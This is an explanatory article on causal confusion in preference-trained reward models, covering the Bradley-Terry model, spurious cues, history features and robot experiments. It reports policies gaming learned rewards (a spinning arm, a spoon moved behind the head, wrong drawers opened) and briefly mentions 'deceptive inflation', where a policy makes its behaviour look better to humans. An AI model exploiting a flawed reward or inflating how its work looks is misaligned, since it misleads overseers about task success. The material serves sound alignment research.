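# Causal confusion and spurious history features in preference-trained reward models

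## What is a preference-trained reward model, and when is it causally confused?

A preference-trained reward model is a learned function that scores an artificial agent's behaviour. Developers fit it to human judgments about which of two examples of behaviour is better, then train the agent to earn high scores. The method suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg, where the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is far from clear which function. The paper applies the method to Atari games and simulated robots. Developers of language models use a similar method, in which people compare written responses instead of a robot's movements.

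A preference-trained reward model is causally confused when its scores depend on features that were only correlated with the preferred behaviour, instead of the features that made people prefer it. The model can still predict people's judgments well, so the confusion is easy to miss, and agents trained on confused models have behaved very badly.

### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ (for a robot arm, say, the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an action $a_t$, which leads to the next state. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function $r(s,a)$ assigns a number to every step, and the sum of those numbers over a trajectory is its return.

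In preference learning, nobody supplies $r$. A labeler compares two trajectories, or short segments of them, and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues used video clips of one to two seconds, and labelers could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them. The true reward is the standard the labeler actually judges by. No one can observe it directly in human labelers, so experimenters often simulate the labeler. They write a reward function, hide it from the learner, and have a program choose whichever trajectory has the higher return. At the end, they use the hidden function to grade the result.

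To get from choices to numbers, researchers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers trajectory $\tau_B$ to trajectory $\tau_A$:

$$P(\tau_B \succ \tau_A) = \frac{\exp(r(\tau_B))}{\exp(r(\tau_A)) + \exp(r(\tau_B))}, \qquad r(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} r(s,a).$$

Suppose $\tau_A$ has return 1 and $\tau_B$ has return 3. Then $\exp(1) \approx 2.7$ and $\exp(3) \approx 20.1$, so the probability that the labeler picks $\tau_B$ is $20.1 / (2.7 + 20.1)$, or about 0.88. Returns of 101 and 103 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how likely each player is to win.

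Comparisons therefore never fix the absolute level of a reward. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) explain in causal terms that, under suitable assumptions about how the data arose, the difference between two rewards is identifiable (recoverable from unlimited data) but the rewards themselves are not. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the comparison unchanged if the two trajectories have the same number of steps. If they don't, the constant is added more times to the longer one.

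The formula assumes that people compare segments by their summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this is wrong. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, and compare two segments of two steps each, one heading toward the goal and the other heading away. Both sum to −2, so the formula gives them even odds of being preferred, though most people would surely choose the one heading toward the goal. Knox and colleagues propose replacing the sum with regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Most work on reward models still uses the sum.

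### Two stages

The first stage fits the reward model, usually a neural network $\hat r$, by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Training does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual choice. In the example above, a choice of $\tau_B$ adds a penalty of about 0.13, and a choice of $\tau_A$ adds about 2.13. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard method for language models. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single score, and fit it by maximum likelihood to pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

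The label applies to the trajectory as a whole. It doesn't identify which steps, or which features of a step, led to the preference, so the network can learn any assignment of credit that reproduces the choices.

In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise $\hat r$. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) kept the two stages separate in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fit the network to a fixed set of comparisons, stopped when its validation error had not fallen for ten passes through the data, and then ran a million steps of reinforcement learning with $\hat r$ in place of the true reward. Christiano and colleagues instead ran both stages at the same time, sending clips of the current policy's behavior to the labeler and refitting the reward model as the answers came in.

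Because the two stages are separate, a reward model's test accuracy may not carry over to the second stage. Researchers usually measure accuracy on held-out comparisons, which are pairs of trajectories from the same source as the training pairs but not used in fitting. In the second stage, the policy generates new trajectories, and training steers it toward those that $\hat r$ scores highly. These may look nothing like the training data. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later applied to is called a distribution shift, and here the optimisation itself can cause it.

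### Causal features and spurious cues

Tien and colleagues draw the situation as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has four kinds of variable besides the rewards and the labels:

| Symbol | What it stands for | Affects the true reward? | Input to the reward model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | causal variables | yes | yes |
| $z$ | nuisance variables | no | yes |
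| $u$ | unobserved variables | yes | no |
| $\eta$ | the labeler's noise and bias | no, only the label | no |

The labeler's choice depends on the true reward and on $\eta$. The reward model $\hat r(x,z)$ takes both $x$ and $z$ because its designer generally doesn't know which inputs belong to which group. The graph allows $z$ to be correlated with $x$. They may share a cause, or the correlation may come from how the trajectories were collected.

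A causal feature is a feature of behaviour that the true reward depends on. A spurious cue is a feature that correlates with preferred behaviour in the training data but does not make it better. A nuisance variable that is unrelated to the labels is only an irrelevant input, and it becomes a spurious cue when it helps to predict them. Causal confusion occurs when a learned model relies on spurious cues in place of causal features. The term comes from work on imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a driving program that brakes when the dashboard brake light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. They also point out that relying on a correlate does no harm as long as the correlation holds wherever the model is used.

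Tien and colleagues call a learned reward misidentified when it has low test error but a policy trained on it performs poorly under the true reward. Causal confusion is one cause of misidentification, but either can occur without the other. A causally confused model can still produce a good policy if the spurious cue it relies on stays correlated with the causal feature throughout policy training. A policy can also perform poorly without any nuisance variable being involved, because the model may use only causal variables but combine them wrongly, or it may lack some $u$ that the labeler cared about.

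*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires that an unconfused model's reward be independent of the non-causal factors. This requirement is useful when read as a claim about interventions: changing $z$ while holding $x$ fixed should not change $\hat r$. For example, if the length of a mathematical solution is a non-causal factor, changing the length without changing the solution's quality should not change the score. Requiring statistical independence in the data would be too strong, because even a perfect reward correlates with length where long solutions tend to be good.

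Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization are related to these terms but distinct from them. Reward hacking is the broader phenomenon of a policy earning high reward through behaviour nobody wanted, and it also happens with hand-written rewards. In goal misgeneralization, as Tien and colleagues use the term, the policy is trained on the true reward throughout but still learns the wrong goal from correlated features of its environment, whereas in reward misidentification the reward itself is wrong.

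### The red box and the blue box

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box big enough to store toys. Every comparison in the training data shows the arm with a large red box in one trajectory and a small blue box in the other, and the labeler always prefers the large red one. Size is the causal feature, and colour is a spurious cue.

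Let the reward model give $w_{\text{size}}$ points for a large box and $w_{\text{colour}}$ points for a red one. In every training pair the preferred trajectory leads by $w_{\text{size}} + w_{\text{colour}}$, so the comparisons bear only on the sum of the two weights. Suppose that the sum is 2. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives these probabilities:

| $w_{\text{size}}$ | $w_{\text{colour}}$ | Large red preferred to small blue | Large blue preferred to small red |
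|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three models fit the training data and any held-out data of the same kind equally well. Their predictions differ only when a large blue box appears next to a small red one, so ten thousand more comparisons like the original ones would not help to choose between them. Hwang and colleagues attribute the problem to each comparison conveying at most one bit of information, which lets a model fit the choice using any feature that correlates with it.

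Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state that when two factors are perfectly correlated in the data, no method can disentangle their effects from that data alone. They add that perfect correlation is unrealistic in practice. If a few large blue boxes appear, unlimited data would be enough to separate the two effects, but with a limited number of comparisons, a strong correlation can cause nearly the same problem as a perfect one.

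### Rewards that depend on the past

So far the reward for a step has depended on the current state and action alone. A model of this kind is Markovian, and its score for a trajectory is the plain sum of $r(s_t,a_t)$. A history-dependent reward model lets the score for a step depend on what came before as well. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the return of such a model as

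$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $h$ is a summary of the past, which starts at a fixed value $h_0$. At every step, the function $\delta$ updates the summary using its old value, the current state and the current action. The model then computes the reward from the updated summary. Early and colleagues fit their models to numerical returns, but the same sum can replace $r(\tau)$ in the Bradley-Terry formula.

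Their test tasks show what $h$ can hold. An agent moves around a square that contains a treasure zone, and the state contains only its position. In one task, the agent loses a point for each step in the treasure zone up to step 50 and gains a point for each step there afterwards, so $h$ has to be a step count, and $\delta$ adds one at each step. In another, the treasure zone gives reward only if the agent has already collected a key from a second zone, so $h$ records whether it has the key, changing from 0 to 1 when the agent enters the key zone and staying at 1. A Markovian model must give an agent at the same position in the treasure zone the same score with or without the key.

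A designer who knows about the key can write that record by hand. Otherwise the model has to learn $\delta$ together with $R$, and $h$ becomes a memory state, a vector that a recurrent network updates at each step to carry information forward. Early and colleagues use a standard recurrent network called a long short-term memory network (LSTM). Step counts, records of events and memory states are all history features, inputs that summarise the past, but the designer chooses the meaning of only the first two.

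There are good reasons to give a reward model history features. Sometimes the order of events is part of the task, as when judges score a gymnastics routine whose moves have no formal beginning or end. Labelers' judgments can also depend on history. In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) observe that people watch a clip from start to finish, so earlier events can affect how they see later ones, and that remarkable moments strongly influence their judgment. Their model therefore computes each step's reward from the whole segment up to that step and multiplies it by a learned weight. If all the weights are 1 and the reward depends only on the current step, the model reduces to the usual formula.

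Memory effects of this sort are hard to place in the causal graph. If a labeler overrates clips that end well, that tendency could be a bias, and so belong to $\eta$, or it could be part of the standard the labeler judges by. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should maximise a reward that includes such biases.

Whether a reward is Markovian also depends on what the designer puts into the state, so a model can be formally Markovian and still take a step count as input. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) treats reward as a function of the entire sequence of states and actions, and represents it by a reward machine, a finite-state machine that takes in events and outputs rewards. Adding the machine's current position to the state makes the reward Markovian again. For the same reason, Early and colleagues pass $h$ to the policy as well as to the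 reward model, since an agent needs to know whether it has the key to plan its next actions. The Atari reward models of Christiano and colleagues scored the last four observations rather than one.

In the causal graph, a Markovian model of the key task leaves the key among the unobserved variables $u$. Adding the record moves the key to $x$, where the model can use it. In a task where the labeler doesn't care about keys, the same record is one of the nuisance variables $z$. It becomes a spurious cue if the better trajectories in the training data also happen to be the ones that passed through the key zone.

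## What happens to policies trained on a confused reward model?

Policies trained on confused reward models have earned high scores from those models while failing badly at the task. Before 2022 the evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as reports of Atari agents exploiting errors in a learned reward. Tien and colleagues then ran the first systematic study, on simulated robots. Later work has confirmed their main finding in other settings. It has also found policies that got better in some ways while getting worse in others, and policies that did well despite a flawed reward.

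### Reaching, feeding and scratching

Tien and colleagues used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a particular spot on a person's arm. Each task has a hand-written reward function, which served as the true reward.

The trajectories came from an expert policy trained on the true reward. Some of the expert's actions, from none to all, were replaced with random ones so that the trajectories varied in quality. A simulated labeler compared every pair of trajectories by their true returns. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, but these came from only 324 trajectories, all generated from the same expert.

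The reward model was a small neural network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. In the first experiment, its inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, each for a million steps, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

On pairs of new trajectories, the reward models picked the better one 96.6% of the time in Reacher, 97.6% in Feeding and 92.8% in Itch Scratching. The policies turned out as follows:

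| Task | Policy trained on | Success rate | Return under the true reward | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | learned reward | 0.10 | −42.7 | 45.0 |
| Reacher | true reward | 0.83 | −5.6 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | learned reward | 0.60 | −27.4 | 277.2 |
| Feeding | true reward | 0.99 | 128.9 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | learned reward | 0.01 | −47.2 | 16.6 |
| Itch Scratching | true reward | 0.97 | 248.4 | 10.3 |

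In Reacher, the policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below an arm that reached the target, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both. The true reward depends only on distance to the target and motor effort, so joint speed is a nuisance variable. In the training data, faster joints went with slightly higher reward, and the model learned a small positive weight on speed. This weight hardly matters at ordinary speeds, but the policy reached speeds that were not in the training data, where the weight added a great deal to the score.

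In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon up to the person's head and even behind it. Let $d$ be the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, negative in front of it and positive behind it. The true reward decreases as the distance $|d|$ grows, but the learned reward increased with $d$. When the spoon approaches from the front, both rewards increase by 10 as it moves from $d=-10$ to $d=0$. At $d=10$, however, the true reward is no higher than at $d=-10$, while the learned reward is higher than at $d=0$, where the spoon reaches the mouth. Most of the training trajectories approached from the front, so they contained little evidence that could correct the mistake.

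In Itch Scratching, the last section of the arm turned in circles while its tip stayed close to the itch. The reward model had put too much weight on the actions of two joints and had made the same kind of sign error as in Feeding.

Reinforcement learning can fail to find the behaviour that a reward favours, so a bad policy alone does not prove that the reward was wrong. But if that had happened here, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher under the learned reward than the bad policy did. The last column of the table shows that it scored lower in all three tasks. The algorithm had found behaviour with a high learned reward, and optimising that reward better would not have favoured the good policy.

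More data did not fix this. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326 raised the success rate in Feeding from 0.06 to 0.44 and then 0.60, but the rate in Itch Scratching never rose above about 0.01. In Reacher, success rose only from 0.04 to 0.10, and the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7 while the reward model's test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%. Policies also performed poorly at every data size in Lunar Lander, another task, in which a spacecraft must land gently. With the largest dataset, the reward model's test accuracy was 94.3%, but the policy's true return was −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward.

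In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reward model trained on 780 comparisons scored the slow policy trained on it above the good one, as in the other tasks. But the model trained on 52,326 comparisons ranked the two correctly, giving the good policy 816 and its own policy 191. Its policy still ran badly, mainly because of problems with the reinforcement learning rather than the reward model. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input.

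### Distractor inputs

Tien and colleagues tested whether nuisance variables, which they call distractors, cause the trouble by removing them from the reward model's inputs. In Reacher, they removed the joint angles, joint speeds and target coordinates, leaving the fingertip's position relative to the target and the motor torques. Policy performance improved greatly, and it got worse almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in. The reward model's test accuracy also rose slightly without distractors, so the comparisons did contain some information about which inputs were irrelevant.

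Removing distractors did not help in Feeding. The main false cue was the signed position of the spoon, which the model needs to work out the distance to the mouth. By a strict reading of the causal graph, the model misused a causal variable. Removing distractors can only eliminate a false cue that has its own input.

Hwang and colleagues simulated their example of the large red box and small blue box with a robot that has to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within a task, and the test swapped the colours. For picking up the cube, the accuracy of a standard reward model that received the positions and other properties of the objects as numbers fell from 98% to 54%. The accuracy of one that received camera images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually favoured the wrong cube. But for pushing the cube, the accuracy of the model with numerical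 inputs fell only from 100% to 98.7%. A perfect correlation in the data can therefore cause confusion but doesn't always. Which feature the model uses also depends on the task and on how easy each feature is to extract from the inputs.

Whether a reward model learns a spurious goal also depends partly on chance. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studied six tasks in small grid worlds. In some, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and calms when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. Chen and colleagues trained with five random seeds and found that the results depended mainly on how many of the five reward models had learned the spurious goal. On a task with lava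 to avoid, ordinary preference learning had a mean return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Given that much variation, the three seeds used by Tien and colleagues are enough to show that severe failures occur, but too few to estimate how often.

### Mistakes and gaps in the labels

The simulated labeler in the main experiment always chose the trajectory with the higher true return. Real people don't, so Tien and colleagues also tried imperfect labelers. They described them by replacing each trajectory's return in the Bradley-Terry formula with

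$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\beta$ controls how consistently the labeler picks the better trajectory, and $\gamma$ controls how much earlier steps count. A perfect labeler has $\beta=\infty$ and $\gamma=1$. They compared it with four others:

- The stochastic labeler has $\beta=1$, so it sometimes picks the worse trajectory, mostly when the two are close.
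- The myopic labeler has $\gamma=0.99$, so a reward 100 steps before the end counts for only about 37% of its value.
- The skipping labeler gives no answer when both trajectories fall below a certain standard.
- The mistaken labeler gives the wrong answer at random 10% of the time.

Noise from the stochastic and skipping labelers made the policies far worse, even though test accuracy was at least as high as with the perfect labeler. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5% that had trained on less data. Although the stochastic labeler got fewer than 3% of the labels wrong, adding more of its comparisons seemed to make performance worse. The policies were even worse when the inputs also contained distractors.

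The skipping labeler is the most interesting of the four because all of its answers can be correct. It only skips comparisons between two bad trajectories. A reward model trained on its answers learns to distinguish good behaviour from bad, but sees few examples of bad behaviour compared with worse. This matters because a policy can easily fall into bad behaviour during training.

Some evidence suggests that reward models for real robots have a similar gap. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three recent models with human evaluators' judgments of robot videos. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with the human ranking of two attempts 72–77% of the time, but on tasks with tools they agreed only 52–62% of the time (chance is 50%). In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising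 their scores. Tian and colleagues blame the scarcity of failed and unsafe attempts in robot datasets. They did not train policies on these rewards, and the three models learned mostly from successful demonstrations or general pretraining instead of human comparisons, so their findings support the skipping result only indirectly.

The number of wrong labels is also a poor guide to how much harm they do. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels in several locomotion tasks, varying how they chose which pairs to mislabel. They mainly used a learning method that tries to detect and correct bad labels. In HalfCheetah with 40% of the labels wrong, the average return was 309 when the errors were random, but only 2 when they fell on the pairs about which the reward model was least certain.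 In Walker, a simulated walking robot, the return was 360 when the errors were concentrated on similar trajectories and 120 when they were random. Li and colleagues suggest that similar trajectories usually have similar returns, so mixing them up does little harm.

They found an even larger contrast when a vision-language model did the labelling. In CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, the smallest labelling model was wrong 45.8% of the time, close to chance. The policy still reached a return of −201, against −2,237 with the same rate of random errors, because the mistakes were mostly about images that looked alike. Tien and colleagues found that noise can make a reward much worse without lowering test accuracy, but a high error rate can also be fairly harmless if the errors fall on pairs that hardly matter.

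### Larger reward models

A small network might rely on simple cues because it cannot represent the true reward. Tien and colleagues therefore tried larger networks, tuning the training settings for each. Performance improved steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance with the largest dataset rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network. On the smallest dataset, larger networks produced worse policies. On a measure of the difference between two rewards, the larger model appeared closer to the true reward on the training trajectories but further from it on those the policy produced.

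Training failed on Itch Scratching at every network size tested. It also failed with the distractors removed, even though the inputs included the tool's previous position and force. Performance rose sharply only when the inputs also included a direct indicator of whether the robot had scratched successfully. The network already had the information needed to work this out but hadn't learned to combine it.

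These networks were tiny by current standards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied much larger models in creative writing. A language model judge, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters, picks the better of two stories written by another language model, and its choices are used to train the writer. Larger judges generally produced better writers, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. So the poor results of scaling in the robot tasks do not carry over to this setting.

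A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that give only a verdict with judges that first write out their reasoning. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every size, but they trained worse writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and writers of 4 billion parameters, the writer trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, while the one trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. Judges taken from partway through training sometimes produced better writers than the final, more accurate versions did.

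It's hard to say why. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, and the ratings came from a third, larger language model trained to predict Reddit votes. The study also didn't look for particular spurious cues. Distribution shift is probably part of the explanation, though. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmark accuracy can be misleading when the policy's outputs differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

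### Causal features missing from the inputs

In the Feeding task, Tien and colleagues removed relevant information instead of adding a distractor. The true reward depends partly on how much food ends up in the person's mouth and how much falls on the floor. They hid the food from the reward model but let the labeler keep judging by it. The policy's success rate fell from 0.97 to 0.04. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

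A policy that could not observe the food but was trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information hurt performance through the learned reward. The reward model put extra weight on the distance between spoon and mouth, which was only part of the true reward, and on a joint angle and two components of the action, which were unrelated to it.

The 0.97 for the fully informed model is much higher than the 0.60 in the main Feeding experiment, which suggests that the result is sensitive to details of the set-up. But the fall to 0.04 is too big to dismiss for that reason. Like the model without the food, a Markovian reward model in the key task lacks information it needs. Leaving out inputs to avoid spurious cues can therefore create new ones.

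A different problem arises when the human, rather than the reward model, has incomplete information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this case mathematically and describes failures including deceptive inflation, in which a policy makes its behaviour look better to the human than it is. In the Feeding task, by contrast, the labeler's judgments were correct, but the reward model lacked the inputs to reproduce them.

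### Flawed rewards that still improve the policy

A flawed reward does not always produce a bad policy. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, found a harmless-looking case in CartPole. Their simulated labeler wanted the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre of the track. The training trajectories came from random actions, and the pole nearly always fell long before the cart neared the edge. The comparisons therefore contained almost no information about cart position, and the learned reward had no clear rule about it. Policies trained from the usual starting point near the centre still did well, which Kalra and Brown call silent misalignment. They also tested policies that started at the edge of the permitted range, where the missing rule matters.

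Learned rewards have been very useful on real robots. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model partly on comparisons between robot videos, including many failed attempts. Further training on the model's scores raised a robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes. With an older reward model, RoboReward, the same robot reached only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave top scores for picking up the wrong object.

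But Robometer has a similar flaw. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used it as the reward to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three. The share of attempts that succeeded rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When they trained the same robot on the true outcome instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. Someone watching only the success rate would have thought the learned reward was working well.

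The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem either. A randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time for wrong-drawer failures. The overall figure stayed high because most of the robot's failures made little progress of any kind and were easy to recognise.

Luo and colleagues explain the joint rise with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of a trajectory under the initial policy, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is then

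$$\pi_\lambda(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(\tau)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Training makes every trajectory more or less common according to its learned reward. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average across all of the initial policy's trajectories. That overall average was only 0.32, because most attempts achieved little, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. Both outcomes therefore became more common, even though the reward model scored successes slightly higher on average.

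They then used this reasoning to predict, before training, what would happen in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube with another cube nearby as a decoy. The formula predicted trouble in only one of three cube arrangements. Training on Robometer raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated wrong-cube stacks in the other two. The drawer result also held on a physical robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures made up 8% of attempts before training, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on the true outcome.

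Harder optimisation can turn this mixed result into a failure. In some of the simulated drawer runs, wrong-drawer attempts got the highest scores, and the policy's success rate fell as it concentrated on them. This is much more like what happened in Reacher and Itch Scratching. The results may differ partly because of where the policies started. The drawer policy could already do the task some of the time, and training mostly shifted it among things it already did. Tien and colleagues trained their policies from scratch, so they could find behaviour as strange as the spinning arm. Penalising the policies for straying from the reward model's training data did not help.

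## Why can the wrong feature predict preferences so well?

A reward model fitted to comparisons gives weight to whatever helps predict the labels. A spurious cue can predict them better than the causal feature does, even if the labeler never looks at the cue. This can happen when the cue correlates with quality in the training data and the model can detect the cue more reliably than it can detect quality.

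### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A labeler always prefers the better of two trajectories. The reward model has to infer quality from its inputs, and its reading of the causal feature points to the preferred trajectory in 90% of pairs. A spurious cue points to the preferred trajectory in 95% of pairs. Given the label, the errors of the two are independent, so 1,000 pairs divide up like this on average:

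| Causal reading | Spurious cue | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| wrong | right | 95 |
| right | wrong | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

The best predictor weights each piece of evidence by its log-odds, which are $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.2$ for the causal reading and $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ for the cue. These weights act as rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, adding 2.2 points to the trajectory that the causal reading favours and 2.9 to the one that the cue favours. When both favour the same trajectory, the model gives it a 99.4% chance of being preferred. When they conflict, the model gives the trajectory favoured by the cue a 68% chance.

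So the causal reading affects the model's confidence but never its choice. The model picks the preferred trajectory in 95% of held-out pairs, as often as the cue alone would. If the cue becomes independent of quality, the model's accuracy drops to 50%, while the causal reading alone would still give 90% accuracy.

Held-out accuracy can't reveal this fault, because the held-out pairs contain the same correlation as the training pairs. A developer who removed the cue would see accuracy fall from 95% to 90%, and would probably put it back.

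The weights depend on how accurately the model measures the causal feature, as well as on what the labeler cares about. Noise in that measurement shifts weight to the cue. If the measurement were right 99% of the time, its weight would be 4.6 and the model would follow it whenever the two conflicted. A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same effect with response length. Preference depends only on a response's content, but the model gets a noisy measurement of content and an exact measurement of length, and content and length share a common cause. A regression gives length a weight of about 0.53 per unit, although its true effect is zero. If content were also measured exactly, that weight would fall to zero with enough data.

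Hwang and colleagues created a similar imbalance with simulated robots that push a puck. In one task, the preferred trajectories had a blue floor and the rejected ones a grey floor. In a second task, the colours were reversed. The rejected trajectories were also much clumsier, because their controller had ten times as much noise in its actions. The reward model still relied on floor colour. When the researchers swapped the colours, a standard model picked the better trajectory only 23% of the time in one task and 11% in the other. One likely reason is that any single frame shows the floor colour, whereas judging skill requires following the movement.

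Random labeling mistakes differ from noise in the model's reading of the causal feature. If the model reads that feature perfectly, the cue adds no information about the label, even when some labels are wrong at random, so the best predictor ignores the cue. With limited data, though, wrong labels make it harder to tell a causal feature from a cue that resembles it. This may partly explain why noisy labels did so much damage in the robot experiments.

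### Why optimisation breaks the correlation

A policy can raise its score by changing the cue alone. In the example, a trajectory with only the cue earns 2.9 points, and one with only the causal feature earns 2.2. About 7% of the training trajectories have the cue without appearing to have the causal feature. Their high scores are justified, since 68% of them were preferred in their pairs, and in most of those cases the reading of the causal feature was wrong. But once a policy produces the cue to raise its score, the cue stops being evidence of quality, and this kind of trajectory can go from 7% of the data to nearly all of the policy's behavior.

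This doesn't have to happen, because a trajectory with both features gets the highest score, 5.1 points. It happens when the cue is easier to produce than the causal feature, when producing one interferes with producing the other, or when the cue can increase without limit. In Reacher, for example, the arm can keep spinning faster even after the fingertip has reached the target and can get no closer.

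These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship to the goal:

- In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest proxy values also selects for noise.
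- In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to extreme cases where the old relationship no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the intervention changes the relationship.
- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

In the simplest case of causal Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, someone sets the proxy directly and changes nothing else. Their example is a teacher who alters students' grades, which doesn't improve learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving reward models. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to use length as a feature. Optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

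Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term for interventions, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also applies it to selecting among existing answers. The distinction matters because informative answers tend to be long, so picking the longest of ten existing answers may help a little, but padding an answer with filler doesn't help. Reinforcement learning can do more than pick from existing behaviour. It changes the policy, and the correlation between cue and quality held only for the policies that generated the training data.

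Optimisation systematically pushes towards the region where the correlation breaks. The learned reward is the true reward plus an error, and training favours whatever makes the total large, including large positive errors. These errors are most likely to remain where there was little data to correct them. The spinning arm in Reacher was therefore a case of extremal as well as causal Goodhart.

### Chance correlations and systematic ones

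Some false cues are accidents of a small sample. An irrelevant feature that favours one trajectory in each pair will match the label about half the time, but in 100 independent pairs it has about a 3% chance of matching 60 or more labels. Among 100 such features, around three would do this by chance, and every extra input, including any record of the past, adds another feature that could. More data removes these correlations. In 10,000 independent pairs, an irrelevant feature would almost never match more than 52% of the labels.

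However, the number of comparisons can make a dataset look larger than it is. The largest training set of Tien and colleagues had 52,326 comparisons, 67 times as many as their smallest, but only about eight times as many trajectories (324 instead of 40). An irrelevant feature's correlation with the return would typically be about 0.06 by chance in 324 trajectories, compared with 0.004 in 52,326 independent ones.

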